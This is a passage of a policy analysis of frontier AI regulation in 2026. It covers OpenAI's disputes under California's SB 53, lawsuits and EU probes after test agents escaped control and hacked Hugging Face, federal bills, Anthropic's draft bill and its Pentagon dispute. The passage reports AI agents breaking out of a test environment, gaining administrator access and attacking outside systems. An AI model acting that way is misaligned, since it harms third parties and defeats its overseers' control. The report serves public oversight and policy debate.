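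OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company admitted the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

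Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously, which makes OpenAI's confidence about the new one harder to accept. OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model, when it already knew which reading would allow the release. This is a problem even though OpenAI may well have intended that reading all along. A company can avoid it by settling the wording beforehand, as the Midas Project said OpenAI should have done.

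The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since. The lack of a case is little evidence of who was right, because the office may have accepted OpenAI's reading, may have decided that it could not prove a breach of an ambiguous rule, or may still be investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

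The Midas Project made a stronger allegation in September. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it uses to meet SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three risk tiers for each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

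OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how those practices match legal requirements. This is a reasonable defence for cyberattacks and weapons, which both documents cover. It works less well for loss of control, which is not a category in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI never assessed that risk, it seems to have broken the newer framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment. The case shows a risk of letting companies keep a binding framework alongside an older one that their staff actually use.

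### The investigations after Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Bonta and attorneys general from both parties had also written to Congress, urging it to regulate large AI models immediately.

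Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that Iowa's attorney general was leading a group of 15 states also seeking information from OpenAI, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over information. The commission asked for documents on the companies' safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It is using general consumer protection law because Congress has not given it a frontier AI law to enforce.

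On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. He too relied on older laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs a whole community. Cities and counties in California used public nuisance law to win a $305 million settlement from lead paint makers in 2019, after 19 years.

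Bonta mainly argues that the break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges in the complaint that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company misled the public by promising strict monitoring and then failing to follow its own policies. OpenAI's published promises are therefore part of the evidence against it, even though SB 53 is not the main basis of the suit.

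OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27 cases by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which noted that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state also claims that when an agent reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. If so, OpenAI's new controls still depended on a person stepping in.

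Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The lawsuit also claims that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the claim about the subpoenas is right, even a state with a transparency law and the power to demand documents has struggled to find out what happened in a company's tests.

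OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had found. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. It is fair to ask why Bonta sued only one company, but the other companies' break-ins do not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Pusateri also pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that OpenAI had produced since July. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

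The state wants each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Prosecutors usually try to count violations in ways that give much larger totals, such as one for every customer a company misled. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). More importantly, it has asked for an injunction, a court order that would force OpenAI to change how it works.

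### From lighter rules to stronger ones

OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to limit what California could require of it. In August, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both. It warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation without improving safety, and that Chinese companies would benefit. SB 53 adopted only a small part of OpenAI's proposal, by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept suitable federal rules in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules.

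OpenAI also served subpoenas on groups that supported SB 53. Calvin, whose organisation, Encode, co-sponsored the bill, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his messages about the bill to legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext for intimidation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said it wanted to understand why Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit, which could explain questions about Musk but hardly explains the demand for messages about SB 53.

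A year later, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* on 22 August. Its requests for shutdown controls and independent audits closely resemble parts of SB 1047. California had left both requirements out of SB 53, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

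The break-in gave OpenAI good reason to change its mind, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) linked the two. But the change also suited the company, which had just promised investors, customers and officials that it would tighten its controls. A law that made rivals do the same would therefore burden it less than before. The request also came barely a week before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. None of this makes the proposals worse, since shutdown controls and audits were already sensible ideas in 2024, when OpenAI opposed the bill that contained them.

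### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI and has a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

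A code of practice spells out how a company can meet these duties. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. More than 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on three drafts. The Commission published the final code in July 2025, about two months late.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying in Brussels, complained that the companies got better access than civil society. Some special access was hard to avoid because the drafters needed to know what companies could carry out, but it gave the companies more chances to argue for weaker wording. The companies did not write the text themselves, though, whereas they do write their own frameworks.

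The code's safety chapter limits a company's freedom more than SB 53 does. A signatory still writes its own framework and sets its own risk tiers, but it must always consider four dangers, which OpenAI later included in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. One of the four is harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed a related danger, persuasion, from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code came out. This is good evidence that a code written by outsiders can affect which dangers a company has to consider.

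Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it, and they normally have to bring in outside evaluators. The deadlines for reporting incidents are tighter than California's. Signatories must file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

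A company that signs the code gets a more predictable regulator, because the Commission will mainly check whether it has followed the code. The Commission may also count this in the company's favour when it sets a fine. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find another way to show that it does, and can expect more questions. The code is close to a safe harbour, but the Commission can still decide that a signatory has broken the Act.

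### The dispute over research

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce the model's dangers, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued for a full year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

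The first serious cases came before these powers took effect. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It acted on the advice of a panel of scientists that includes Bengio, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bengio also helped write the code, which gives the panel useful knowledge of the rules but makes it less independent of them.

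The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to people quoted anonymously in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson for the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption lets developers experiment without first meeting rules meant for finished products. Some lawyers argue that it covers this case, since the agents escaped during tests. But a Commission official told Punto Informatico that, while the Commission would not apply the rules to testing as such, they do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

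The Act gives the official's reading some support, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a working company has reached the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for trials that a developer deliberately sets up outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside one. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale, because its provider has a continuing duty to manage its dangers. CBS News reported that one of the two models OpenAI was testing had never been released, so the Commission may have a stronger case over the other.

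If the companies win this argument, European law will barely apply to some of their most dangerous work. Even if the Commission wins, a company could run risky tests without breaking the Act until something went wrong. Legislators could avoid both outcomes by setting minimum precautions for tests of dangerous models, whether or not anything escapes.

### Who can stop a model

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code |
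|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the safeguard? | Legislators wrote the law; each company writes its framework | Legislators wrote the Act and independent experts led work on the code; each company writes its framework |
| Who can change it? | The company can change its framework, but must publish its reasons | The company can change its framework, but must tell the AI Office |
| Who can check that the company keeps it? | The attorney general, mostly from what the company discloses | The Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate models |
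| Who can stop the company? | Nobody | The Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

SB 53 gives no official the power to block the release of a model, however dangerous. A company could publish a framework that allowed a reckless release, follow it exactly and still comply with the law. The European Commission could act in that situation, because the AI Act itself imposes duties that a company cannot remove by rewriting its framework.

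The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than the fine. In the invented race, if each company's earnings are its sales for the year, the largest EU fine on the company that earns 10 would be 0.3, but the company would have to lose more than 5 for waiting to be the better choice. Losing the European market could cost it much more than 0.3, but that would be enough only if Europe provided more than half of its sales or if other countries also withdrew the model.

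The Commission has not yet used this power on a frontier model, and doing so would take some political courage. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension. In California, Bonta sued OpenAI even though the state had a financial reason to hesitate. AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

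Withdrawing a model from sale would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the main model responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never sold. The injunction Bonta is seeking could require OpenAI to change how it tests models internally, before anyone outside the company can use them. But Bonta first has to prove his case, and OpenAI can keep training new models while the court decides.

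## The bills in Congress and the companies' part in drafting them

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but by early December 2026 its members had put forward three detailed proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would let the federal government block a dangerous model, which California's law does not let anyone do. Anthropic had also written a bill and shown it privately to a few congressional offices.

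### Three proposals for a federal regulator

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of frontier models. They differ on who should do the testing and whether a company needs permission before it releases a model.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
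|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it? | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How can the government block a model? | By an order against a dangerous model | By refusing to approve its release | By an order against a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
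| What happens to stronger state laws? | They stand | They stand | They stand |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Any company that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on it and disclose incidents, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The heaviest duty would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* in Amuse on X, a newsletter critical of the bill. These companies would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

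That would fix the main weakness of California's law, which lets a company write a reckless framework and follow it. But the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. So a verifier could apparently find a company's framework inadequate, and the company could still release its next model.

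The MONITOR Act would require companies to get officials' approval before every release of an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act puts the burden on officials to show that a model is dangerous. In the invented race, neither company could release a model without approval, so neither would lose by waiting. Schiff's reasoning is similar. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him blaming "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem that the industry faces worldwide.

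Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a company's own staff could use them, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Trahan has put liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

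The draft's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful test of these proposals because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not have applied. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers models that companies use internally, but few people would have called this model an imminent catastrophe beforehand. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing such a case, since federal evaluators would have been on site. But to catch the problem, they would have had to inspect the test environment as well as the model, because the agents escaped during a test.

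A fourth bill shows how easily legislators can miss this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Either limit would probably exclude the break-in that prompted the bill.

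Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump has called an AI takeover a "hoax" and prefers companies to police themselves, though the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revisions.

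### What happens to state law

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, was for a long time a condition of any federal AI bill. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard to replace many of them (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

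LawAI, a legal think tank, described Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, from June, as a compromise in which Trahan accepted broad preemption in return for substantial federal safety rules. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said it would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

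In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed this to three subjects: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This would let states be stricter than the federal law but not more lenient.

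Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within 30 days. California could keep its 15-day deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A floor would also require a state that allowed 60 days to shorten its deadline. The comparison would be harder if a state had tougher audits than the federal law but slower reporting, because a court or an agency would have to decide whether the state law was more protective.

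Companies reasonably object that a federal floor doesn't give them one set of rules. A company that releases the same model everywhere may have to follow the strictest state's law across the country. That is a real expense, but frontier companies can afford it, and without state laws the United States would so far have had no transparency law for frontier AI.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

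Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. The draft let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

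These numbers come from California's law, which uses them to define the dangers that a company must describe and plan for. Anthropic's draft instead used them to decide when the government could act. A high threshold does much more harm in the draft than in California's law, because officials could not stop a model until they could show that a disaster was close.

The table compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act as it stood when the company was circulating the draft. It draws on CNA's account and on Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

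| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a company? | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department; no common licensing standard | Verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses, under qualifications it sets |
| Who can block a model? | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Which state laws would give way? | Rules on risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports | New obligations on the same three subjects |

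The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in places. It gave evaluators better access to information and had them work continuously, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. But companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule would not have stopped a company from replacing a strict evaluator with a more lenient one.

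Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for writing one, but thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways, because it gave the regulator almost no power to write new rules and less emergency power. Mowshowitz was much harsher, and thought Anthropic was more worried about what the government might do to Anthropic than about whether the government could control everyone. He also objected to the timing, because a deal in the last weeks of a Republican Congress could have overridden state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement.

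Bullock offered the best defence of the weak emergency power, writing that somebody who takes safety seriously might still limit it if they did not trust the president to use it fairly. Anthropic had reason to think about this, since the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A judge would protect a company from a political order, but going to court takes time, and the draft barred every other federal agency from stopping the model in the meantime.

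Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law, said the draft did not do enough for public safety. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, complained that it would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups, according to a Russian-language article, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Both criticisms could be right, since a law can cover many companies without being able to stop any of them.

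Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on 18 October. He said Anthropic had turned its published ideas into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see them written as a bill. He conceded that the wording on state law was not precise enough, and said a new version would clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He said Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level.

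Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, not to describe its ideal law. He still concluded that Anthropic seemed roughly content with a compromise that he found unacceptable. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". It is hard to see how the October draft would count as strong, since it has no binding safety standards and sets such a high bar for blocking a model.

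Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill since. But on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that went much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, pass independent tests, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before proceeding. The government could block models it judged unsafe. Evaluators would also work inside each company, and the legislation might include the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

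The November outline is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to Anthropic's own October draft. The draft would have let companies proceed until officials proved an emergency, while the outline would make companies show that they were ready. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet in legislative form, which may explain part of the difference. An outline also commits a company to very little, because no court can enforce it and it doesn't have to define its terms. The next text Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence of what the company wants.

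### How capture could work

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want to be regulated, because a rule that keeps out new competitors can be worth more to them than a subsidy they would have to share. The public pays for such a rule in small amounts that few people notice, while the firms that benefit have a strong incentive to follow the details.

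The most innocent way companies influence bills is by providing expertise, since officials depend on them for much of what they know about AI. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI that gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who objected to the forums at the time, point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the public could not check what the executives said, and that the resulting report emphasised funding and contained little about guardrails. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the executives persuaded the senators or the senators already agreed with them.

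Lobbying is more deliberate. OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act by September, according to Washington Examiner reports that Amuse on X cites. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that parts of the industry fought Obernolte and Trahan's June draft because of what opponents called its "aggressive auditing regime". It is harder to argue that the industry has captured lawmakers when its members lobby against each other.

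Campaign money is divided in the same way. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. These were initial sums, not totals for the midterm elections, and Transformer, which published the comparison of the three bills, expects spending in 2028 to be far higher than in the midterms. The split gives candidates some freedom to oppose one company with another's help, but candidates on either side may end up indebted to an AI company.

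Rules can also favour large firms by costing every firm the same amount. Suppose audits and reports cost $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so it would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by reserving its most expensive duty for companies with revenue above $5 billion, for which $50 million is at most 1 per cent of revenue. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said this would spare smaller innovators from red tape, which seems fair based on the bill's text. Amuse on X worries about a shortage of verifiers, with long queues and unexplained refusals. That could happen, but only the largest companies would be in the queue, because no others would need a licensed verifier. A fast-growing company would need one only after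 passing both the revenue and the spending thresholds.

### Open models and the incumbents

The charge of protectionism is strongest for rules that affect open models, which anybody can download and run. These models are often cheaper than the services that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so rules that hampered them would help both companies. The developer of an open model cannot monitor its users, add a filter later or switch off the copies that other people hold. If the law required a kill switch, OpenAI would have to do some engineering work, but the developer of an open model might be unable to comply at all. Liability could be just as uneven, since a developer who gives a model away collects no money from users to cover the claims.

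The same facts also make a dangerous open model harder to control. If a company found that its model could help people make a biological weapon, it could withdraw a paid service the same day, but it couldn't recall millions of downloads. So a rule that burdens open models more heavily may protect the public, incumbents or both. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the charge of protecting incumbents by covering only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, but this means it wouldn't cover a dangerous model that was free.

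One reply companies make to the charge of capture is that they have knowledge legislators need. This is true, and it is a reason to let companies testify, answer questions and comment publicly on a draft. It is a weaker reason to let a company write the text in private, as Anthropic did with a draft that the public learned of only because somebody leaked it.

The other reply is that some of the companies' proposals would bind them too. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that Anthropic backed the state's transparency law in 2025, when it could have waited for federal action. How much this proves depends on how much the company would have to change. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one required little change from Anthropic and more from its less careful rivals. The 60- to 90-day wait is better evidence of sincerity. It is much longer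 than the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out, and it would affect companies at the frontier most because they gain the most from using each new model to build the next.

President Trump voiced the suspicion in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". AI company leaders may expect regulation to bankrupt other companies instead. They may also believe, as many of their employees say, that the danger is real and that they can't slow down unless a law makes their rivals slow down too.

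The two explanations predict different behaviour. A company that wants protection from rivals should favour rules that cover small firms and oppose penalties that would hurt a large one. A company that is mainly worried about the danger should accept evaluators it cannot choose and a power to block its own models. By this test, Anthropic's October draft looks more like an attempt to gain protection from rivals, while Amodei's November outline looks more like a response to the danger. Support for audits and disclosure is weaker evidence for either explanation. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already support them.

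Distrust of the president and self-interest could explain the weak emergency power equally well. Congress could guard against political abuse by giving the power to a regulator whom the president cannot dismiss at will, or by letting an order take effect at once and having a judge review it within days. Anthropic's worry about such abuse would be believable if it supported a strong emergency power on those terms, but self-interest would be the likelier explanation if it still wanted a judge to approve every order in advance.

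Other evidence would come only after a law had passed. The signs of capture would be fewer new developers, rising fees for evaluators and open models disappearing, with no fall in accidents. If the law were working, evaluators would find serious faults in the largest companies' models, and the companies would have to fix them before release. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market for verifiers every year, including barriers to entry and the verifiers' independence. The office would also need to collect accident figures.

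## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a company limit the government rejected

In 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of its contracts after the company insisted on a safeguard that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything legal. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. One court has struck down one of the designations, and another court has upheld the other.

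### Two limits in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed, largely uncontested history of the dispute. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, whose terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

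Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract. It could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop everything except the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that all its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use".

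In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for each limit. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to power them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

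Amodei objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and he argued that the law did not yet account for this.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the local radio station WFMD. He and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, since Amodei counted buying records as surveillance and thought it was still legal.

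Two smaller disagreements made the dispute worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael took this to mean that Anthropic was claiming the right to approve military operations. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

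On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused two days later.

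On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

### What a designation does to a business

Anthropic was the first US company to publicly receive such a designation, according to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*. Hegseth sent two letters under two laws, and each law has its own route through the courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

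| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Which technology does it cover? | National security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
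| Which court heard the case? | A federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on 27 August | The Pentagon, on 25 September |

The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under the designation, for example, a software firm that used Claude to build planning tools for the army and accounting tools for a bank would have to stop using it for the army's tools but could keep using it for the bank's. Hegseth's broader order would have forced the firm to choose between doing business with Anthropic and with the military. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth that power, as Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary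 of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) had argued on the day he posted the order.

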